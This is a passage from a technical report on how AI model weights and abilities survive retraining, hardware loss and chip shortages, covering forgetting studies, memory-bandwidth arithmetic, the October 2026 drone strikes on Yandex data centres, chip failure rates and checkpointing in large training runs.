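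The model can still forget while the adapter is switched on. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than training all the weights. They used the same low learning rate for every method, and adapters usually need a higher one, so this single comparison may be unfair to LoRA. The main advantage of adapters is that users can remove them. Some developers merge the adapter into the weights to simplify running the model, and they lose this advantage if they delete the original weights.

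### Why reinforcement learning can forget less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, to compare models equally good at the new task, and gave each six tests of older abilities. Scores on these tests fell after supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment, but hardly changed after reinforcement learning. A model that controls a robot arm showed a similar difference.

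Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They measure the change by KL divergence, which can be written as

KL = sum over all answers of q × ln(q/p)

where p is the probability of an answer before training and q its probability afterwards. Suppose that a model gives a correct answer in its usual style 20% of the time and in an unfamiliar style 1% of the time, and is wrong in the remaining 79%. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the proportions among the correct ones, which become 95% and 5%. The KL divergence is then 1.56. If all the supplied examples are in the unfamiliar style, supervised fine-tuning pushes that style towards 100%, and the divergence towards 4.61. Both models are always right, but the second has moved much further. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the old proportions is the smallest change, by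 this measure, that makes every answer correct.

They then looked for quantities that predict forgetting. In a small experiment with pictures of digits and clothes, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting when calculated as written above, and for 96% when p and q were swapped. The distance the weights moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. They also constructed a set of supervised examples that changed the network's answers as little as possible, and training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers that the model trains on. In the experiments with language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

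Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights, but KL divergence was a weaker predictor of forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 (about 27% of the variation). In their simulations, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting if the new task was far enough from what the model already did. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting if the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less computation than reinforcement learning.

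A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) gives further reason to doubt any single measure of distance. Two training methods moved a model almost equally far by another measure, but one version kept 95% of its old performance and the other kept only 83%.

### Forgetting in released models

These experiments train models on one narrow task, but developers usually mix many kinds of data. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 combinations of a released model and a further stage of training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the stage and wrongly after it, because a model that loses 10 correct answers and gains 10 others keeps the same average score. They also corrected for lucky guesses.

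Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. Performance fell most on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics and logic often improved. Harmon and colleagues found no clear difference in forgetting between supervised and reinforcement learning, so the advantage found in controlled experiments may be small compared with the effects of data and training length. Mixing the weights of the old and new versions did not reliably restore what the model had lost.

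Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how models formatted their answers. Models trained on programming sometimes put their answers inside computer code, where the marking program could not find them, and others gave a number when the test required a letter. A clearer instruction or a better marking program might recover these answers without more training.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also suggests that size helps. Models fine-tuned on school mathematics became less safe and less helpful as their KL divergence grew, but the larger ones lost less. *CapTrack* (2026) points out that most studies test only a small part of what people use models for, so studies that report small losses may still miss important ones. Harmon and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows whether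 their results hold for the largest models.

### When long training makes new learning harder

A network that has trained for a very long time can also become worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training networks on long sequences of image tasks. With standard methods, the networks eventually learned new tasks no better than a much simpler network would. Continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random values prevented the decline.

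Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn, in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained the models on several languages in sequence and used Vietnamese to test how well they could still learn. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning. The decline started later in larger models, but the time before it started grew more slowly than model size. They also found some loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause.

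K2-Horizon-375B has more than 1,000 times as many weights as the largest of these models, and it is unclear whether any model of that size has trained long enough for the effect to matter. If one has, repairing it would take more training than usual, and the savings test would be harder to interpret. Slow relearning could mean that the model had lost the ability to learn quickly, even if it still had much of its old knowledge.

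### Keeping the old checkpoint

An owner who keeps the checkpoint from before retraining can undo all of these losses by loading it. This works even if retraining completely erased an ability, and it also restores the model's earlier capacity to learn.

Going back to the old checkpoint means losing what the model has learned since, unless the owner keeps both versions and sends each request to the better one. The owner can also use the old checkpoint in a second attempt at retraining, to generate text for replay, supply the predictions that the new version should preserve, and check question by question what has changed. It may take months to notice the loss of an ability that few users need, so the owner should keep the old checkpoint well after the new version has passed its first tests.

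## The hardware needed to run surviving weights

An old checkpoint restores a lost ability only if its owner has a machine that can run it. The machine's memory size determines whether the weights fit, and its memory read speed limits how quickly the model answers.

### Memory and speed

Take a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has roughly these proportions. After rounding to 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte:

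memory for the weights = 1,000 billion × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

data read for each token = 32 billion × 0.5 bytes = 16 gigabytes

The processor has to fetch these 16 gigabytes again for every token, because its own built-in storage holds only a small fraction of them. The rate at which it can fetch data, the memory bandwidth, caps the speed for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ data read for each token

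A few expensive desktop computers read their memory at around 800 gigabytes per second. An ordinary PC manages about 100, and a fast solid-state drive about 5. K2-Horizon-375B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from 2026, come out on either side of the example:

| Model at 4 bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Data read for each token | Tokens per second at 800 GB/s | At 100 GB/s | At 5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
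| Example with a trillion weights | 500 GB | 16 GB | 50 | 6 | 0.3 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 190 GB | 12 GB | 68 | 8 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | 25 GB | 33 | 4 | 0.2 |

For the example model, an answer of 500 tokens (a little under 400 words) takes 10 seconds at the highest speed, 80 seconds at PC speed and 27 minutes from the drive. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would need almost nine hours from the drive. Somebody with one hard question and no other model might accept that wait, but it is too slow for a conversation.

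Real speeds are usually lower, because programs rarely use the full bandwidth and the machine also has to read stored intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Speeds can exceed the cap if a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, because one reading of the weights may then yield several tokens. This helps mixture-of-experts models less, since the guessed tokens may need different experts.

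Processing a long input depends more on the speed of arithmetic than on bandwidth, because the program can handle many input tokens in one pass. Each token takes about two operations per weight used, so a document of 10,000 tokens takes the example model 640 trillion operations. A PC processor that does a trillion per second would need 11 minutes before it produced the first word of the answer. A gaming graphics card can be a hundred times faster at this if the weights reach it quickly enough.

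The memory can be split across several machines. Four PCs with 128 gigabytes each could hold a quarter of the layers apiece and pass each token's row of numbers from one to the next. The row takes only about 15 kilobytes, so an office network is fast enough. But the PCs work one after another, so a single user gets output no faster than from one PC with enough memory.

If the PC still has too little memory, the software can keep the most frequently used experts in memory and leave the others on the drive. Suppose that 80% of the weights a token needs are already in memory. The PC then reads 12.8 gigabytes from memory at 100 gigabytes per second and 3.2 gigabytes from the drive at 5 gigabytes per second. This takes 0.77 seconds, which gives 1.3 tokens per second, four times the speed from the drive alone.

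Mixture-of-experts models suit poor hardware because they use only some of their weights for each token. A model that used all its trillion weights would have to read 500 gigabytes per token, which would take 100 seconds from the drive.

### One working copy and a service for millions

A PC that writes 6 tokens per second around the clock produces about 520,000 tokens a day. If each user needs 5,000 tokens a day, it can serve roughly 100 people, provided they are willing to wait their turn. This may be enough for a hospital or a small research institute. A popular assistant needs far more hardware, although the number of machines grows more slowly than the number of users.

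The saving comes from batching, in which the software reads the weights once and uses them for many conversations. The eight-chip server that IFM recommends for K2-Horizon-375B can read about 38,400 gigabytes per second. For a single user, it must read 47 gigabytes of the unrounded model for each token, which limits it to about 800 tokens per second. With 200 conversations at once, the tokens together need nearly all the experts, so the server reads the whole 758-gigabyte file at every step, which takes 20 milliseconds. Each user gets 50 tokens per second, and the server produces 10,000 in total, twelve times as many as with a single user.

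Ten million users at 5,000 tokens a day would need an average of 579,000 tokens per second, or 58 such servers. If demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, the operator would need about 175 servers, with 1,400 chips in total. The chips alone would draw about a megawatt. These figures are optimistic because they assume perfect use of the bandwidth and no spare machines.

If 90% of those servers burned down, the model would still run, and the remaining servers could serve about a million people as before. The operator could also give everyone shorter answers, limit the number of questions or switch to a smaller model. A service can therefore return quickly after a disaster, but with reduced capacity or quality.

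### What a gaming graphics card can run

Many more people own a gaming graphics card than an eight-chip server. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a single top-end card matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. Its example was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read it at about 1,800 gigabytes per second. A model with 32 billion weights at 4 bits fills half of that memory. If every token uses all the weights, memory speed limits the model to about 110 tokens per second.

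If the lag has stayed the same, a card bought at the end of 2026 can run a model comparable to the best models of late 2025 to mid-2026. This estimate, like Epoch's for open models in general, is based on benchmarks, so the lag in everyday work is probably longer. Small models also store fewer facts. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, 32 billion weights could store at most 8 gigabytes of usable facts, compared with 250 for a trillion weights. A searchable copy of an encyclopaedia on the same computer would make up for some of the difference.

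The estimate reflects new, smaller models that developers have trained to reach scores similar to those of last year's largest model, which still does not fit on a gaming card. Producing such models requires training capacity, so if all training stopped, owners of gaming cards would be left with the small models that already existed.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026, a war put a large AI operator in something close to this position. Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine as well as taxi, payment, cloud and AI services. Its website lists five data centres, two in the Moscow region and one each in the Ryazan, Kaluga and Vladimir regions, according to CNews' *Смещен с постов топ-менеджер, построивший дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026). Ukrainian drones hit the three outside the Moscow region within four days. Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026) gives their power capacity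 and their condition after the last strike:

| Site | Night of the strike | Capacity | Condition on 11 October | AI supercomputers at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, Ryazan region | 7–8 October | about 12 MW | Out of action | Chervonenkis, Lyapunov |
| Kaluga | 8–9 October | 63 MW | Partly out of action | None |
| Vladimir | 10–11 October | about 40 MW | Stopped completely | Galushkin |

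Together the three sites had about 6% of Russia's data centre capacity. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a source familiar with Yandex's systems, who told the news outlet The Bell that the company could cope with losing one data centre. The source said that losing two would cause serious problems, and that damage to three could endanger Yandex's core services.

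Vedomosti reported in *Часть функций Алисы AI работает с перебоями после атак на дата-центры* (2026) that parts of Alice AI, Yandex's assistant, were unstable on 9 October. Two days later, two zones of the company's cloud were down and two were working. AI Studio, which gives the cloud's customers access to AI models, was only partly available, according to 72news.ru's *Яндекс сообщил о последствиях удара дрона по дата-центру во Владимире* (2026).

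By 14 October, three days after the last strike, Yandex had restored most functions of the Alice AI chat. Users could again generate text and images, work with files and choose an "Expert" mode for complex tasks. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: большинство устройств с Алисой AI снова доступны* (2026) adds that access through the website and the app was still partial and calls through the company's smart speakers did not work. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reports that on 29 October Yandex announced the key functions of all its services were back, while its engineers kept working on the rest.

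Alice AI returned in three days, which is far too short a time to train a replacement, so usable weights very likely survived. Its return also shows that Yandex had, or found, enough chips elsewhere to run them. Yandex does not appear to have disclosed where it kept the weights, how many people the restored assistant could serve, or whether it used the same models as before. Most users would see little difference if the same app ran a smaller model.

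AI also had to compete with other services for the surviving machines. Yandex's managers said on 2 December that the company had given priority to payments and access to money, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). They also said it had opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Three rival providers agreed to take in Yandex's cloud customers. An industry source told Kommersant that Yandex had stopped reserving capacity for other companies to keep it for itself, which Yandex denied.

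On 2 November President Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for services on an official list, so that those services stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns. If an AI model is not on such a list, it could survive an attack intact and its operators could still have to wait for chips to run it.

### Whether the supercomputers survived

Yandex uses the three supercomputers to train its language models, including YandexGPT, and to support its services. For more than two weeks after the first strike, the company did not comment on their condition. Meduza reported in *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) that four specialists interviewed by the science outlet T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity was seriously damaged.

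The specialists based their argument on how Yandex cools its servers. Fans draw outside air through filters and blow it past the electronics, which saves energy. At one new data centre, total electricity use is only about 10% higher than what the computing equipment draws, according to Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates*. But during a fire, the same fans can spread smoke to machines that the flames never reach. Soot conducts electricity, so particles between two contacts can cause a short circuit, and other combustion products corrode the metal. The specialists expected that cleaning could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. However, they had not inspected the machines, and the damage would have depended heavily on the state of the filters.

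On 26 October Yandex said all three of its supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them out of their old locations. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would spread them over different sites. They are separate clusters, so the distance between them should not slow a training run that uses only one. Yandex did not say when it would restart them, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

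No one seems to have independently confirmed Yandex's account. The company has an interest in reassuring customers and investors, and moving a machine does not prove that it works. The specialists were reasoning from how such buildings usually burn. Most but not all of the chips may have survived, which would fit the evidence on both sides fairly well.

All three were still in the November 2026 TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a machine can stay on the list because of an old speed test. OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) lists them as having 1,592, 1,088 and 1,096 Nvidia A100 chips, or 3,776 in total. Yandex's managers answered questions about the recovery on 2 December, but Vedomosti's summary of their answers did not mention the supercomputers. By then the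 machines had been out of service for at least two weeks in October, and possibly for eight weeks.

Such a loss would affect training more than inference. An A100's peak speed is about a seventh of a B200's, so all three machines together match roughly 520 B200s. That is slightly more than the 480 that the Solar Open plan assigned to training a model of 102.6 billion weights for three months. Losing all three machines would stop Yandex from training a model of that size unless it had other chips. But just one of the 199 eight-chip servers in Chervonenkis has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, enough to run K2-Horizon-375B with its weights rounded to 8 bits each.

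If the strikes destroyed the chips, Russia could not easily replace them, because they are American-designed and subject to export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* argues that the strikes probably set back Russian AI for this reason, although Russia was already years behind the United States and China.

### What Yandex lost for good

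In November, Yandex said its engineers had restored access to 97.16% of "client data in Yandex Cloud". It said the other 2.84% was permanently lost because equipment was critically damaged and the customers concerned had no backups on the platform. Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Yandex said customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

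The statement doesn't specify what the 2.84% is a share of. Inc. Russia read it as a share of everything stored on the platform, which is the more literal reading. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) read it as a share of the data affected by the strikes. If only half of the platform's data was affected, the loss under TechRadar's reading would be 1.42% of the total. The figure presumably measures volume, but the statement doesn't give the unit, the total amount or the number of customers. TechRadar notes that Yandex did not break the loss down by data centre.

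Even 2.84% of a 100-petabyte store would hold more than 3,700 files the size of K2-Horizon-375B's. Any one customer could have lost none, some or all of their data. Some may have lost the only copy of a model they had fine-tuned, but none of the accounts of the loss mentions weights.

Yandex Disk, the company's public file storage service, did better at the same sites. By 30 November users could open 99.99% of their data again, and Yandex had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. The service kept copies at different sites and could deliver a file as long as one copy was accessible. *Данные не пропадут* (2026), on the technology site iXBT, describes how it also used erasure coding. The recovery still took several weeks because Yandex had to move equipment and check damaged drives. Anyone whose only copy of a model was on Disk would probably have got it back, but not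 in time for an urgent need.

Yandex has since switched on backups by default for new virtual machines, which are rented cloud computers, though customers can turn the backups off. The company advises customers to keep at least one copy somewhere else, which would also have saved the data in Bahrain.

### If nobody made new chips

Yandex can hope to buy replacement chips from somewhere. If worldwide production stopped, the existing chips would have to last, and their number would shrink as they failed. The simplest model assumes that a constant share fails each year:

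N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

N₀ is the number of chips at the start, t is the time in years, λ is the yearly failure rate and e is about 2.718. Half of the chips have failed after 0.693 ÷ λ years.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) offers a way to estimate λ. Over 54 days, Meta trained a model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and recorded the causes of unexpected interruptions. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' main memory another 72:

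1. 220 failures among 16,384 chips is 1.34% in 54 days.
2. A year has 6.76 such periods, so the yearly rate is about 9%.
3. 0.693 ÷ 0.09 gives a half-life of 7.7 years.

This λ may well be too high, because a fault can interrupt a training run without permanently disabling the chip. Some faults disappear after a restart or once a technician reseats the part. If half of the faulty chips return to service for good, λ falls to 4.5% and the half-life doubles. Training also keeps chips hot and under nearly full load for weeks. Running them at lower power with better cooling should make them last longer.

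Ageing works in the other direction. Electronics often fail at a fairly high rate when new, then at a low and steady one, and more often again as materials wear out. Meta's chips were new, so 54 days of records contain no information about the tenth year. The table compares the constant rates with one that starts at 9% and rises by 1.5 percentage points each year, an invented figure for illustration:

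| Assumption | Half-life | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the failed chips return to service | 15.4 years | 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| No repair | 7.7 years | 64% | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| No repair, and the rate rises with age | 5.3 years | 53% | 19% | 0.8% | 0.008% |

The three assumptions give similar results for the first few years but vastly different ones after 20 years. Yandex built its A100 supercomputers in 2021 and still wants to train models on them, which is weak evidence against very rapid ageing, though the company hasn't said how many chips it has replaced.

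The biggest known AI data centres had the computing power of 15.8 million H100s in November 2026, according to an Epoch AI analysis that ITPro cites in *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). If this stock consisted entirely of H100s, about a million would still work after 30 years at a constant 9% annual failure rate, but only about 1,200 with the rising rate. Those 1,200 chips would fill 150 servers, each able to run K2-Horizon-375B at 8 bits per weight. Most owners would be unable to train a comparable model long before then, because training needs hundreds of chips in one place.

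Most of the stock is also new. ITPro cites a second Epoch estimate, from February 2026, that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If sales have grown steadily at that rate, 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old. If production halted, the stock would therefore still have most of its working life left.

A chip is only useful in a working server, so spare parts matter as much as the failure rate. If chips fail at a rate of 9% a year and an owner of many eight-chip servers never swaps parts, the chance that all eight chips in a given server still work after five years is 2.7%. If technicians move good chips from broken servers into others, they could keep about 64% of the servers full. They would also need power supplies, fans and network parts, which fail too. Some recent chips are soldered onto larger boards, and swapping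 those takes equipment that few operators own.

An owner who needs only one running copy could run the servers one at a time and leave the rest switched off. Unpowered chips wear much more slowly, though moisture, corrosion and ageing capacitors still damage the boards. The owner should also store the drivers, the programs that let the operating system control the chips. Old software can stay in use for a long time. Yandex's supercomputers, for example, run a 2016 version of the Ubuntu operating system.

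### Power and chip factories

Running a single copy takes little electricity. An eight-chip server draws perhaps 10 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply with about 70 litres of fuel a day. A desktop computer that draws 300 watts would need around 2 litres a day. An owner with a generator or solar panels could therefore keep a copy running through a blackout for as long as fuel or sunlight was available. Large services depend on the grid because they need far more power. The Vladimir site alone could draw as much as 4,000 eight-chip servers.

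Two power lines, like two copies of a file, can share a risk. In March 2025 one of Yandex's data centres had a major outage despite having two independent lines, each able to supply it alone. Both lines came from the same substation, which failed. Data Center Dynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation* reports Yandex's statement that nothing like this had happened there in 15 years.

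New chips come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns. An earthquake, a blockade or a war around Taiwan could cut supply worldwide. A new factory takes several years to build and needs machines and trained staff from the same small group of companies.

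Hardware supply was tight even without such a disaster. Only 27 new systems entered the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest in its history, which ITPro attributes to AI companies buying up memory and other components. After the strikes on Yandex, an industry source told Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that market participants thought it would be nearly impossible to obtain many servers before the end of the year.

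If the most advanced chip factories stopped, older ones could still make slower processors and memory. These would be poorly suited to training a large model, but a machine with enough ordinary memory can already run K2-Horizon-375B slowly. Most PCs have too little memory, but a second-hand server may have enough.

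## How unfinished training runs survive hardware failures

In a training run on thousands of chips, one failure can stop all of them. Developers save checkpoints throughout the run, so after a failure they only have to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint.

### Why one failed chip stops the others

In each training step, groups of chips process different parts of the batch, and the chips within a group usually hold different parts of the model. All the chips must combine their gradients before the weights can change, so if one doesn't send its gradients, the others wait. *LLM360 K2* (2025), the report on an open model with 65 billion weights, describes a run in which the failure of any one of 480 chips meant restarting the whole job. After a failure, the team replaced the faulty server with one of four spares and loaded the latest checkpoint.

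Larger runs fail more often. If chips fail independently, the average time between failures in a run is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's training on 16,384 chips. That is one every 3.1 hours for the whole run, but only one every 5.8 years per chip. About 78% of these interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because automatic tools handled the rest.

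Some clusters are less reliable. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on only 1,024 chips, about six times the failure rate per chip.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

To continue as if nothing had happened, the training program needs four things from the checkpoint:

- The weights, at the full precision that training uses.
- The optimizer state.
- The position in the data, meaning which texts the run has already used. Without it, the model would see some texts twice or miss others.
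- The random state, meaning the current state of the random number generators that, for example, shuffle the texts.

For K2-Horizon-375B, the weights and optimizer state fill about 4.5 terabytes, while the position in the data and the random state take very little space. A run can rebuild most of its optimizer state, and it can also continue without the data position or the random state. But without those two, engineers could no longer repeat earlier steps exactly, which they sometimes need to do to find a faulty chip.

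### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Let C be the time it takes to write a checkpoint, M the average time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. The share of time lost is then roughly

lost share ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that this average holds whatever statistical pattern the failures follow. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the rule that Young published in 1974:

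T = √(2 × C × M)

In the Llama 3 run, M was about 186 minutes. If writing a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes:

| Interval between checkpoints | Time spent saving | Repeated work | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 1.3% | 21.3% |
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 40 minutes | 2.5% | 10.8% | 13.3% |
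| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.2% | 17.8% |

These figures leave out the time needed to restart. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, so each checkpoint probably paused training for less than a minute.

The interval doesn't have to match the rule exactly. An interval twice as long as the best one increases the lost time by only a quarter, and one three times as long by two thirds. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a run on 504 chips, found intervals about three times the optimum in two phases of training. But the run failed only once every 56 hours and lost about an hour each time, so failures took up less than 2% of the time. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, and gives an interval of 48 minutes. That would be the best choice if, for instance, saving took one minute and the run failed every 19 hours.

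C includes only the time when the chips are idle, and developers can shorten that time. In the two-stage method of *MegaScale* (2024), each chip copies its data into its server's ordinary memory within several seconds and resumes training. A background program then sends the copy to shared storage. If C falls to five seconds, the best interval for the Llama 3 run is under six minutes and the loss is 3%. However, if a server fails before the transfer is complete, the copy in its memory is lost and the run has to restart from the previous checkpoint.

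### Backups in neighbouring machines

Machines can also back up each other's data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each machine copies its share of the weights and optimizer state to another machine's memory whenever the network is idle. The system saves after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%.

The system keeps the backup outside the group of machines that work closely with the one holding the original, so that removing the group doesn't remove both copies. When the system cannot tell which machine is faulty, it removes the whole group, typically eight machines of which only one or two are at fault. This wastes a few good machines but takes less time than searching for the faulty ones.

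When a run is backed up after every step, a failure leaves little work to repeat, and most of the remaining lost time comes from restarting. Wan and colleagues keep spare machines in a low-power mode with the software already loaded. They use past failure rates to calculate how many spares would be enough 99% of the time. A job on 1,024 machines needs four. In their tests, restarting with these spares was about 11 times faster than stopping the job and requesting all the machines again. A three-month run on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

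About 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform over three months were deliberate restarts in which engineers changed the code or data. The system holds less urgent changes until the next failure, so that one restart both recovers the run and applies the changes.

Later systems restart even faster. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports recovering and loading the saved state in 13 to 16 seconds, compared with 71 to 166 seconds for GEMINI, a 2023 backup system unrelated to Google's models. *TierCheck* (2026) adds small checkpoints that hold only recent changes. After a software failure, redoing the lost work takes just 4 to 9 seconds. At these speeds, finding the faulty machine and reconnecting the others can take longer than loading the data.

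### Continuing without the failed machines

A run can continue after a hardware failure if the remaining chips hold a complete copy of the model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a local failure delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more. The run then continued at about 97% of its normal speed while the failed part recovered.

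Overall, the chips were computing 93.4% of the time. Engineers needed to repeat or roll back about 4.5% of the steps to investigate problems, so roughly 89% of the time went into new progress. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) compares the 93.4% with 97% for the first Gemini model, which Google trained at a smaller scale. Better methods had not fully made up for the increase in size.

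At 100,000 chips, restarting everything becomes very expensive. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a failure would occur every 18 minutes and that a full restart would take 10. Only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would be left for training. Merely reconnecting the chips takes about 200 seconds at this size, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. Their method at Meta restarts only part of the cluster:

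1. The cluster consists of several replicas. Each has thousands of chips, holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch.
2. When a chip fails, its replica stops. The others combine their gradients without it and carry on.
3. The system rebuilds the stopped replica with a spare server. During one training step, its chips fetch the current checkpoint directly from chips in the healthy replicas.
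4. At the end of that step, the returning replica contributes a gradient of zero and receives the combined gradient of the others. It makes the same change to its weights as they do, so all the copies match again.

In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the pause from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%. The benefit depends on how often the chips fail. An earlier run on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight chips per server, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 50 minutes at that rate, and even full restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the model, but extrapolated this from experiments on 256 chips.

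Replicas that exchange gradients at every step need a very fast network, so Meta puts them in nearby buildings. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a method for sites that are far apart. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on its own data. At each step, the copies exchange only one of the model's 24 pieces, through a central program that averages the changes and does not wait for slow or missing groups. The method needs roughly a hundredth of the network capacity that ordinary training does.

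The Google team tested training on separate groups of chips by simulating failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. Eight separate groups used 88% of the available chip time productively, compared with 58% for a single run that can shrink when chips fail. A model with 5 billion weights scored about the same on text tests either way (69.8 and 69.7). The assumed failure rate is almost six times that of the Llama 3 run, so the advantage would be smaller on chips as reliable as Llama 3's. The experiments used only thousands of real chips, and the largest model had 9 billion weights.

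Some systems can recover without a checkpoint. *Leto* (2026) describes a way to do this for some failures using the surviving hardware, and CheckFree does it by averaging neighbouring layers.

### Chips that compute wrongly without stopping

All of these methods depend on noticing the failure. In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong numbers but reports no error. The cause is often a hidden defect that appears only at certain temperatures or under heavy use. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that training strains chips enough to expose defects that factory tests miss. Because the chips combine their gradients, an error on one can affect the weights on all of them.

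Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent corruption. Google expected such corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini model every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). In Meta's 32,000-chip run, numerical errors, including silent corruption, caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to only seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. These investigations took several hours to several days.

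In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and ran the same training on both. The program they used gives identical results on healthy chips, so any difference came from corruption.

The errors in a single step were usually small, though on the worst server they reached 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty server looked like that on a healthy one, but the weights drifted away from the healthy server's. One server showed no difference for 450 steps before its weights began to drift quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although some servers made far more errors than others, so a few errors may be enough to make the weights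 diverge.

Different weights do not necessarily make a model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on six sets of questions. On most of the faulty servers, the model became about as accurate as on a healthy one, and its answers differed from the healthy server's no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. But on one server, the loss jumped near the end of training on one set of questions, and the model's accuracy on that set was 0% instead of 91%. Two other servers had similar jumps on the same questions earlier in training, and their models recovered.

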